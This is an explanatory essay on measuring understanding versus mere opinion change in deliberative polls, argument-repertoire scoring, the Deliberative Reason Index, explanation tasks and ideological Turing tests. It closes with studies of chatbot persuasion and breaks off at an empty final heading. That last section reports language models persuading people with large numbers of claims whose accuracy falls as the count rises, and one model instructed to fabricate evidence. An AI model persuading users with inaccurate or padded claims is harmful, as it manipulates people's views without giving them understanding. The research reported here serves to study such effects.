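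About 89% of statements answering an individual gave at least some justification, compared with 69% of those addressed to the group. Westwood then counted how many justified statements each participant had received from people more liberal and more conservative than themselves. Each justified statement from a more liberal speaker was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale, depending on the issue. Each one from a more conservative speaker was associated with a smaller conservative shift, of 0.06 to 0.10 points, on three of the four issues.

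Larger gains in knowledge did not predict larger changes in opinion. Westwood's overall quiz had 31 questions, so fewer people would have run out of room to improve than in Manchester. Westwood also compared knowledge gains with the size of opinion change, regardless of direction, which would have detected an effect even if new facts had pushed people opposite ways. In the one significant result, people who learned more changed their opinions less. Westwood suggests that knowledge may matter more in polls on obscure subjects, where participants arrive without firm views. The New Haven results fit this, but crime was not an obscure subject in Britain in 1994.

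Westwood concludes that persuasion drives most of the change. The transcripts show that the people who changed were often the ones to whom others had addressed reasons, but they can't show that the reasons caused the change. The analysis counted only justified statements, so it did not compare them with unjustified remarks to the same person. Being singled out in front of a group may be enough to make someone change position. The arguments were also not assigned at random, and people who sound undecided may attract more of them. Finally, Westwood assumed that liberals argued the liberal side and conservatives the conservative side, and a check of 100 statements suggested that this was reasonable.

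### Polls with an automated moderator

Some recent deliberative polls have been about AI, and some polls now use software instead of a human moderator. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people, for example in housing and healthcare. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. Control groups help show whether opinions would have changed without the deliberation, but not why the participants changed theirs.

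Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured more than opinion in three online polls from 2021 to 2023. An automated moderator ran the small groups and gave each speaker in the queue up to 45 seconds. In two of the polls, on the metaverse and on generative AI, the researchers measured whether discussion changed people's positions relative to one another. The following example uses three invented participants, with their opinions on a scale from 0 to 10.

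| Participant | Before | After, in case 1 | After, in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Bruno | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The final scores are 4, 5 and 6 in both cases, so the average and the spread are the same. In case 1 everyone keeps their place, as they might if they had all drifted towards the middle. In case 2 Asha has gone from the lowest score to the highest. Kendall's rank correlation distinguishes the cases by comparing every pair of people. If no two people tie, it is:

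(pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

This gives 3/3 = 1 in case 1. In case 2, only Bruno and Chloe keep their order, so the result is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

Participants changed places more than the control group did on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people may have engaged with the substance and not just drifted towards the average. The result does count against simple conformity to the middle, but if Petra trusts an expert and Colin doesn't, they may also change places without either following the argument. An argument that everyone understood and found equally convincing could move them all by the same amount, leaving their order unchanged.

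For the third poll, of students at American colleges, Goyal and colleagues could match transcripts to the questionnaires. They used a language model to score 6,232 statements for the side each one took, how well the speaker justified it, and whether it added anything new. Groups tended to move towards the side that got more support in discussion, and this link was stronger where speakers justified their views better. New information did not have a similar effect. The link also held, a little more weakly, for people who had not spoken on the topic. This fits Westwood's findings, with the advantage that it compares better and worse justifications. But the poll had no control group, and the scores describe the reasons people heard, which no student had to explain afterwards.

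AI researchers have since proposed using deliberative polls as a standard for chatbots. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* presents DeliberationBench, which is based on the idea that an AI system should influence a user's views the way a deliberative poll on the same topic would. If the comparison uses only changes in opinion, a chatbot could meet the standard even if its users had deferred to it and could not explain a single argument.

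## Scoring the reasons people give

The quizzes at deliberative polls ask only for facts. Asking people to write down their reasons comes closer to testing understanding. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) proposed scoring the answers by *argument repertoire*, the number of relevant reasons a person can give for their own opinion plus the number they can give for the opposite one.

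### Counting reasons on both sides

The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire* describes the procedure, which Cappella and colleagues used during the American presidential campaign of 2000. People first rated how favourable they were towards each of the two main parties on a four-point scale. They then wrote down why they felt that way and why other people might feel the opposite. Each relevant reason earned one point. A reason counted as relevant if people recognised it as plausible in public debate, so "I know some Republicans" earned nothing.

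Here is how a coder might score four people's reasons for or against the council lowering the speed limit on Mill Road. Colin has picked up a leaflet against the change.

| Person | Reasons for own view | Reasons for the other view | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (for) | Slower collisions kill fewer people; the delay is under a minute | Drivers may ignore the sign | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Omar (against) | Drivers won't obey a sign on a wide, straight road | Slower collisions kill fewer people | 1 + 1 = 2 |
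| Petra (for) | "She's an engineer, she must know" | Journeys will take longer | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Colin (against) | Buses will miss the train; traffic will move to side streets; signs cost money; shops will lose customers | Less noise; safer crossings | 4 + 2 = 6 |

Petra's low score seems right, although another coder might give her a point for citing an expert. Colin's score is harder to defend because he may only have remembered a leaflet, yet he has three times as many points as Omar, who found the most doubtful premise in the engineer's letter.

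The count doesn't depend on whether a reason is true. Colin would still score his point if shops on similar streets had gained customers after a change like this one. Cappella and colleagues left accuracy out because it is often hard to tell what thinking led to a reason. For example, someone who favours the Republicans for helping the poor more than the rich might be mistaken about the party's policies, or may believe that the poor eventually benefit when the rich get richer.

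A weak reason also scores as much as a strong one, and respondents don't have to explain how a reason supports the conclusion. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn, whose work inspired the measure, had set a higher standard, under which the best answers included genuine evidence, counterarguments and a reply to them. But she needed face-to-face interviews with a series of follow-up questions to get even a little evidence out of people, and such interviews are impractical in a large survey.

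Cappella and colleagues found that their measure was reliable and that high scorers were more likely to attend online discussions during the campaign and to speak up in them. High scorers also tend to be older and better educated, know more about politics, follow the news and talk about politics more often. Some of them probably understand the arguments better. Others may just be used to writing and talking about their opinions, and a quiet person who understands one argument thoroughly will score below them.

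The wording and layout of the form also affect how many arguments people give. In an experiment reported in *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020), people gave an average of 6.50 arguments when the page included a prompt about word count and 5.05 when it didn't. Dividing the answer box into parts had a similar effect (6.40 against 5.15). People could not have learned much about the subject from either feature. A researcher who wants to know whether a message has added to the arguments people know therefore has to use the same form before and after the message, and give that form to a control group as well.

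### Hearing the other side

The half of the score that covers opponents' reasons is more informative. Most people have practice defending their own opinion, but to list reasons against it they must have learned something from people who disagree. Listing these reasons is still easier than writing as an opponent would.

Price, Cappella and Nir (2002), in *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?*, used the measure in a survey of 1,684 Americans in February and March 2000. People who encountered more disagreement in their political conversations could give more reasons, especially reasons why others might disagree with them. If they were only more talkative, their lists of reasons for their own side should have grown about as much, so this pattern suggests that they had learned something from their opponents.

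The survey does not prove that meeting disagreement teaches people the other side's case, because it did not assign anyone to meet disagreement. People who already know the other side's case may enjoy arguing with opponents more and seek them out. The online discussions raise a similar difficulty. Participants tended to score higher on the issues they had discussed, but people who already had high scores were also more likely to take part.

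Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing what each person reads in an experiment. For *News quality and public opinion* (2018), 557 people read a news item about a local dispute over storing carbon dioxide underground. The researchers varied how well the item supported its arguments and how far it showed the two sides working towards a solution. They concluded that better reporting of this kind would improve the quality of public opinion, which they measured by argument repertoire. But readers who have just seen a well-supported argument can repeat it, so a higher count soon afterwards may reflect recall.

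### Comparing people's reasons with their choices

Colin could list four reasons against the lower limit and still hold his opinion only because he dislikes the council. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is an attempt to measure, across a whole group, whether people's reasons fit their choices. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people who have reasoned well together should share an understanding of which considerations matter and what follows from them, even if they disagree about what to do. The more two people differ about the risks of nuclear power and climate change, the more they should differ about building nuclear power stations.

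Participants complete two tasks, both before and after the discussion. First, they sort 20 to 40 statements from most to least agreement. Niemeyer and colleagues call these statements, which include both facts and values, *considerations*. Participants then rank a smaller number of policies. In a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, one statement was that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs. The five policies ranged from laying bitumen to closing the road.

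Next, the researchers compare every possible pair of participants. One correlation shows how similar the two people's answers are on the considerations, and another shows how similar their rankings of the policies are. Both run from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The gap between the two correlations is the pair's inconsistency. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula for the group's score that amounts to this:

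DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs)

A group with no gaps scores 1. Random answers give a score of about 0, and scores below 0 are possible.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Petra attend a forum on Mill Road, but this time Petra has not read the engineer's letter. They rank only four statements and four policies, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Ruth | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statements (1 = agrees most)** | | | |
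| Drivers will obey a 20 sign | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Speed humps are too noisy | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A minute's delay is a small price for safety | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The road is so wide that it invites speeding | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Policies (1 = likes best)** | | | |
| Lower the limit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Install speed cameras | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Build speed humps | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Change nothing | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With four items and no ties, the correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. On the statements, Ruth and Omar differ by 2, 0, 1 and 3 places:

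1 − (4 + 0 + 1 + 9)/10 = −0.4

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Ruth and Petra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Omar and Petra | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 1.0/3, or about 0.33, so the DRI is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Ruth and Omar disagree about most things, but they are perfectly consistent with each other because they disagree about the policies exactly as much as about the considerations. The widest gap is between Ruth and Petra, who see the street similarly but want different things done about it.

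### Nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, all in Western countries. It rose in 16 of them and fell in three. The average rise, after they allowed for differences between forums, was 0.113. These are some of the results, including both of the control groups, whose members answered the questions twice without taking part in a forum:

| Group | People | DRI before | DRI after |
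|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track, citizens' jury | 12 | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, control group | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Uppsala, briefed on how to deliberate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, wrote its own rules and had mindfulness training | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Australia, genome editing, control group | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Australia, genome editing, citizens' jury | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The control groups are small, but they give some evidence that people do not become more consistent just by answering the same questions again. They cannot separate the effect of the discussion from that of the information participants received, and Niemeyer and colleagues accept that information alone can raise the index. The analysis also covers only 387 of the 722 forum participants. If the people who skipped a questionnaire were less engaged than the rest, the reported average rise is probably too high.

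Group building at the start of a forum was the best predictor of improvement. *How Deliberation Happens* ranks it on five levels, from almost no introductions to groups that wrote their own rules and also had mental training. Each extra level was associated with a DRI about 0.08 higher. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones. Niemeyer and colleagues expected group building to work partly by increasing trust, which would make people more willing to listen to different views. But trust would also make people more willing to take someone's word for something.

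### Whether consistency shows understanding

According to Niemeyer and colleagues, a high DRI suggests that people have come to understand how their own and others' preferences relate to the reasons for them. The questionnaire does not ask anyone to explain this relation. People may have become consistent because they worked through the arguments, or because they adopted a confident speaker's opinions.

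Niemeyer and colleagues reply that pressure to conform should lower the index, since people would come to agree on the policies without agreeing any more on the considerations. But conformity can also raise the index, depending on where the group starts. If Petra copies Ruth's ranking of the policies without changing her view of the statements, her gap with Ruth shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. Her gap with Omar grows from 0.2 to 0.4, but the group's DRI still rises from 0.33 to 0.60.

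Many real groups start out like Ruth and Petra. Niemeyer and colleagues report that before deliberation, people often agree more on the considerations than on the policies. If people in such a group go along with others on the policies alone, the index can rise until agreement on policies matches agreement on considerations. In the citizens' assemblies that Flechtner used for one comparison, agreement on policies rose by 0.104 and agreement on considerations by 0.077. Flechtner infers that people brought their choices into line with considerations they shared. That may be right, but mere conformity on the policies could produce the same two figures.

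If Petra copies Ruth's view of the statements as well, the DRI rises to 1. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that conformity on both sets of answers would raise the index, but they give two reasons for doubting that it explains their results. The first is that participants answer in private, so they gain nothing socially by conforming. This makes it unlikely that people were pretending to agree, but it doesn't rule out cases like Petra's, because she trusts Ruth and has sincerely changed her mind.

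Their other reason is that pairs who still disagreed after the discussion had also become more consistent. Deference to rival speakers could produce this, though conformity to a single majority view would not. If Petra copied all of Ruth's answers and Colin copied all of Omar's, the group would form two camps, with a correlation of −0.4 between them on both sets of answers. Every gap would be zero, even if Petra and Colin could not explain anything they had copied.

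Experts could have a similar influence. Niemeyer and colleagues think a whole group is unlikely to adopt an expert's account unknowingly, because the account would have to be very comprehensive and persuasive to win over people with such different views, and because forums invite advocates from several sides. They found no sign that expert framing drove the changes, and they cite Westwood's finding that participants in deliberation are mostly persuaded by each other. They add, correctly, that there would be nothing wrong with accepting an expert's account after reflecting on it, but the index does not show who has reflected.

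Outright copying is unlikely, since hardly anyone could memorise another person's answers to 30 statements, and anyone who did would know that person's position in detail. More plausibly, a good speaker gives the group a simple story, such as that the Bloomfield Track is ruining the reef and so should close. People who remember the story can then answer many of the statements in a way that fits their choice. They have at least connected a reason with a policy, which the Manchester quiz did not require. To test whether they understand the connection, a researcher could ask how they would rank the policies if engineers had found a way to stop the erosion. Those who still put closure first should be able to give another reason.

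The index is also a poor guide to what any one person understands. Each participant has an individual score, which uses only the pairs that include them. According to RDocumentation's *get_dri*, the group's score is the average of these individual scores. Before Petra copies anything, Ruth's individual score is 0.2 and Omar's is 0.8, although nothing in their answers suggests that Omar has thought more carefully. Once Petra has copied both sets of Ruth's answers, Ruth's score rises to 1, even though Ruth has not changed any of her answers.

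A group's reasoning can also seem to improve when people leave. At one forum on climate change, the most convinced sceptics walked out after they realised their views would not prevail. Niemeyer and colleagues report that deliberative reason improved once they had gone. The people who stayed may well have reasoned better, but they also had fewer objections to deal with.

Like argument repertoire, the DRI does not measure whether anyone's beliefs are true. This is deliberate, so that researchers don't decide for the participants what counts as a good outcome. As a result, a group that shares a mistaken belief about erosion and draws the same conclusions from it can get a high score.

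### Later uses of the index

Researchers have to write a new set of statements for every topic, usually after long interviews and a study of the media. In *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, a thesis on automating this work, Flechtner (2025) says that the effort has limited the use of the index and that the lack of a standard method makes results hard to compare. Niemeyer and colleagues agree that scores are strictly comparable only when groups answer the same questionnaire. If the statements leave out the consideration that matters most to some participants, they may wrongly appear inconsistent. Flechtner had a language model draft statements from news articles for the Bevölkerungsrat 2025, a Swiss citizens' assembly on the cost of health care. Using many articles should reduce the risk of missing an important consideration, if the newspapers have covered it.

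Flechtner's later study applied the DRI to groups of five AI agents, using models from late 2025 such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. It included 1,980 runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In 1,320 runs the agents discussed the topic between the two questionnaires, and in the rest they answered both without any discussion. On an automated score from 0 to 4 for qualities such as respect and giving reasons, their discussions averaged 2.94, close to the 2.98 for human participants in Europolis. But even when the instructions explained what good deliberation involves, the DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies.

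The agents also began with much more similar opinions than people did, and the average distance between two agents' questionnaire answers was about a third of that between two people's. Flechtner argues that when the index rises in such a group, the members may only have aligned views that were already similar, without reconciling any real differences. The same could happen in a group of like-minded people, so it makes sense to report how varied a group was at the start along with its DRI.

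In a smaller trial of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents distinct outlooks based on the answers of real assembly members. The agents' opening answers were then more varied than the human groups', but the DRI did not improve. The agents came to agree more on the considerations, but their agreement on the policies hardly changed.

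## Asking people to explain a policy or pass for an opponent

Argument repertoire counts people's reasons without testing whether they know how a policy works. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil devised a task that can test this, although they used it for household objects and not for policies. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
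2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, saying how each step causes the next.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data.

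### What the drop shows about self-ratings

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the task to policies such as a flat tax and merit pay for teachers. After 198 Americans tried to explain how two such policies work, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. Nobody told them anything about the policies between the two ratings, so their understanding presumably stayed much the same. Researchers who rely on people's own ratings will therefore get different answers depending on whether they ask before or after people try to explain. The same problem affects studies in which people say how much they learned from a chatbot.

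The second rating is still a self-rating, so it may not be accurate. In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, people also lowered their ratings for speedometers after explaining helicopters or zippers. Failing to explain a zipper is little evidence of how well someone understands speedometers, so part of the drop seems to be a general loss of confidence. But the drop also contains some information about understanding. Ratings fell further when there was a bigger gap between how well people thought they understood something and how well they explained it, as scored by ChatGPT.

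Some people may also have understood the question differently the first time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. If people first rate their ability to use a zipper and then have to describe its teeth and slider, they may give a lower second rating because they have corrected their reading of the question.

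A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by scoring the explanations. Suppose Petra rates her understanding of the Mill Road proposal at 5, tries to explain it, and then lowers her rating to 3. Her explanation, "the council puts up a sign and it gets safer", is better evidence of her understanding than either rating.

### Whether explaining a policy moderates opinions

Fernbach and colleagues were mainly interested in opinions. They expected people who discovered how little they understood a policy to become less sure of their position and move towards the middle of the scale. To measure this, they converted each 7-point rating into an extremity score:

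extremity = |rating − 4|

Ruth, who gave the lower limit a 6, and Omar, who gave it a 2, would both score 2.

In the first experiment, 87 people rated their positions before and after explaining, and their average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some may have softened their answers only because they felt obliged to after writing a poor explanation. The other 111 people therefore rated their positions only after explaining, and their extremity averaged 1.19.

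The second experiment tested whether thinking harder about a policy moderates opinions even without an explanation. In it, 47 people explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their own positions. Opinions became more moderate among those who explained but did not change among those who listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that reasons can draw on values and hearsay, which require little knowledge. For example, Petra could write "she's an engineer, she must know" and feel she had done what the researcher asked.

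The difference between the two groups was borderline significant, however. Fernbach and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05, but the test statistic they give, F(1, 110) = 3.90, corresponds to about 0.051.

In a third experiment, participants could keep a 20-cent bonus or donate it to a group campaigning on the policy. Among the 92 people in the analysis, those with the strongest initial views were more likely to donate if they had listed reasons than if they had explained the policy.

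Later researchers tried to repeat these results with larger samples. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. People reported less understanding after explaining, but their opinions did not become reliably more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who articulated their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions, the opposite of what Fernbach and colleagues had predicted.

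The drop in self-rated understanding has held up better. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018), in *I know that I know nothing*, tested whether explaining policies would reduce people's prejudice against groups with different politics. It did not in either the first preregistered experiment, with 296 people, or the second, with 492. In the second experiment, self-rated understanding fell by 0.24 points among those who explained policies and did not change significantly among those who listed reasons.

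Voelkel and colleagues also found uneven dropout, a problem that could affect all experiments of this kind. In their second experiment, 41% of the people asked to explain policies dropped out, compared with 25% of those asked for reasons. They say that Fernbach and colleagues' studies had similar imbalances. If the people who struggle most with explaining leave, the two groups are no longer comparable, and a difference in their opinions may come from who stayed rather than from the task.

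The larger replications make it unlikely that explaining a policy moderates opinions by much. Even a reliable effect would not have shown that anyone understood the policy better. Someone who fails to explain a carbon market discovers that they don't understand it, without learning how it works. They may then trust an expert instead. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues report in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* that making people feel less knowledgeable made them more willing to revise their beliefs towards those of economists, even when the knowledge in question had nothing to do with the economic issue. An explanation task placed before a persuasive message could therefore increase deference to the message's author.

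### Passing for an opponent

People can explain how a policy works without giving anyone's argument for it. In a post for Econlib (2011), the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of whether people can give their opponents' arguments. He was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan called it an *ideological Turing test*, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. In his proposal, Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

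Another Econlib post describes a similar experiment from 1972, in which Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked student supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical member of each side would endorse. Other students then accepted or rejected the statements attributed to their own side. Both sides rejected more of the statements written by their opponents than of those written by their own side.

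Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a larger version in Britain on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of each topic, and asked each for three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them.

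Brand and colleagues used two standards for passing. An imitation met the absolute standard if a real supporter of the position marked "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative standard if its rating was at least as high as the average rating for genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point on the 7-point scale.

| Position imitated | Writers | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of imitations | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
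|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Non-vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Not vegan | Vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For vaccines | Opponents | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | Supporters | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Leave the EU | Remainers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
| Remain in the EU | Leavers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

On the absolute standard, vegans seem much worse than non-vegans at imitating their opponents, but non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons written by other non-vegans. The relative standard allows for this, and neither side did reliably better by that standard on any topic. It was very easy for vegans to meet, though. The average of 4.49 rounds down to 4, labelled "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation could pass without any non-vegan agreeing with it.

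Brand and colleagues expected people to do better if they often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents, but found no evidence of this. People who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral, though the size of this difference depended heavily on the pass mark. For veganism, 70% of those who passed on the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. On the relative standard, the shares were 58% and 56%.

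*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, reports a 2019 US study by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols. They had 902 Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words on why they belonged to one of the two parties. They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers were pretending. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. Both groups could earn a bonus for doing well.

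Readers did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party. Mastroianni and colleagues measured this with *d′* ("d-prime"), which compares how often readers call genuine and fake statements real:

d′ = z(share of genuine statements called real) − z(share of fakes called real)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If readers call 60% of genuine statements and 60% of fakes real, d′ is 0. Someone who saw only the figure for fakes might think the writers were very skilled, when the readers were just inclined to call any statement real. Readers in this experiment did say "real" too often, so the comparison with genuine statements matters.

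Strong partisans were as good as moderates at imitating the other party. Writers could not predict how convincing their own statements would be, which is another reason to distrust self-assessment.

One experiment had a less encouraging result. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans paid people on both sides of the American health care debate to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare. Experimental History reports that they represented the other side poorly. The topic may explain the difference, since anyone who follows the news knows roughly what each party stands for, but health insurance is more technical.

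### What a convincing imitation shows

A person can sound like a supporter without giving a supporter's argument. Suppose Colin and Omar, who both oppose the lower limit on Mill Road, write as if they were in favour:

| Writer | Imitation |
|---|---|
| Colin | "I walk my two girls to school along that road and my heart is in my mouth every morning. Enough is enough." |
| Omar | "Drivers would slow down under a lower limit, and slower collisions kill fewer pedestrians. That justifies a delay of under a minute." |

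Readers might well believe Colin and suspect Omar, although only Omar has reconstructed the engineer's argument. Something like this happened to Ilya Somin, a libertarian who tried to pass as a liberal soon after Caplan's proposal. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), Somin reports that more readers found the attempt unconvincing than convincing. Somin partly blames a lack of aggressive rhetoric, which is a fault of style. Somin also says readers were on their guard because they knew they were judging a libertarian.

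Genuine supporters can also fail the test. Readers of the American statements could not tell real from fake, so they rejected real ones about as often as fakes. A computer model did better, classifying about 70% of statements correctly, so the two kinds did differ, though not necessarily in their reasoning. One person who tried the task online judged a statement real because it was long and rambling and contained a specific local anecdote.

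Before anyone rated the reasons, Brand and colleagues reduced the influence of style by putting them all into the first person and removing insults. A jibe about idiots who fear vaccines, for example, became "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". This edit rightly keeps the mistaken idea for real opponents of vaccines to reject. But the raters still judged agreement, and people can agree with a reason that explains very little. Non-vegans would probably agree with "I like the taste of meat". Brand and colleagues chose to measure agreement because they wanted to know whether people are familiar with the reasons their opponents commonly give, not whether they can construct the best case.

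A researcher who wants to test whether people understand an argument needs a stricter version of this test. Judges should not know who wrote each text, and an editor should put genuine and imitated texts into the same plain style without fixing the reasoning. Genuine supporters should also take the test, so that the researcher can see when they fail. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest longer texts or live questioning, which was part of Caplan's original plan, but they warn that genuine supporters might also look suspicious under questioning.

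Asking the right questions can help more than extending the conversation. A judge could ask each writer whether the engineer's argument supports a lower limit on Station Road, where speed humps already slow the traffic. Colin's anxious parent would probably say yes, and so would Petra, who really supports the change on Mill Road. If other supporters vote on who sounds authentic, both could pass. Markers who score the answers against the engineer's argument would fail both and pass Omar, who does not believe its conclusion.

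## Chatbots that argue about politics

Experiments on AI persuasion rarely ask people anything as demanding as the Station Road question. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared human persuaders with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The studies had 17,422 participants, and overall neither kind of persuader did reliably better. They provided 12 comparisons, with these outcomes:

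| Outcome | Comparisons | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | 4 | Rated their view of an issue |
| Policy support | 3 | Rated how far they supported a policy |
| Perceived effectiveness | 2 | Rated how effective a message seemed |
| Agreement | 1 | Rated how far they agreed with a claim |
| Intention | 1 | Said what they intended to do |
| Compliance | 1 | Chose an answer in a quiz after someone had argued for it |

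Petra, who trusts the engineer but can't explain the letter, could count as a success on all of these. Hölbling and colleagues used one outcome for each comparison and looked only for measures of persuasion, so some of the studies may also have asked comprehension questions that they did not include.

Other experiments record more than this but don't test understanding. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, participants also rated how confident they were in their views and how persuasive they had found the message or conversation. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks, and each time wrote at least 50 words about their updated thoughts on the topic. A marker could score these answers for reconstruction of the chatbot's argument, although the question asked only for people's own thoughts.

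### Persuasion by many claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments used 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the best available at the time. In each persuasive conversation, a model argued for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final score of the participants a model tried to persuade and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

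Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10.5 points, 52% more than its message did. For GPT-4o the advantage was 41%. People in a conversation can raise objections and ask about anything they don't follow, which should help them understand the argument. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so these people also read much more material than the others, and the comparison can't show whether better understanding or the extra material made the conversations more persuasive.

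A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This suggests that people were not just being agreeable at the end of the session, but they could have kept the conclusion and forgotten the reasons, or never understood them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models' instructions, telling them, for example, to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The most effective instruction, to present a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions that led to more factual claims generally moved opinion more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation between the number of claims and the change in opinion was 0.76, although the data were compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.99.

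An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall when the models made more claims. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

The false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up evidence, its claims became less accurate, but it persuaded people no better. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict greater persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

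Suppose a chatbot gives Petra 25 facts about speed limits, including the stopping distance at 30 miles per hour, the price of a road sign and the date of Britain's first speed limit. She may raise her rating of a lower limit because she sees why the stopping distance matters, or because she thinks that anyone with 25 facts must be right. Because people can be persuaded in this second way, Petty and Cacioppo count the number of arguments as a peripheral cue. To understand the argument, Petra would have to identify the few facts that support a lower limit, explain how they support it, and recognize which are necessary to the conclusion.

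Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims without testing whether participants could do any of this. A later study could pad a short argument with true but irrelevant claims. If the padding persuaded people as well as relevant evidence did, they would probably be responding to the amount of information rather than to how well it supported the conclusion.

### Feeling informed and signing a petition

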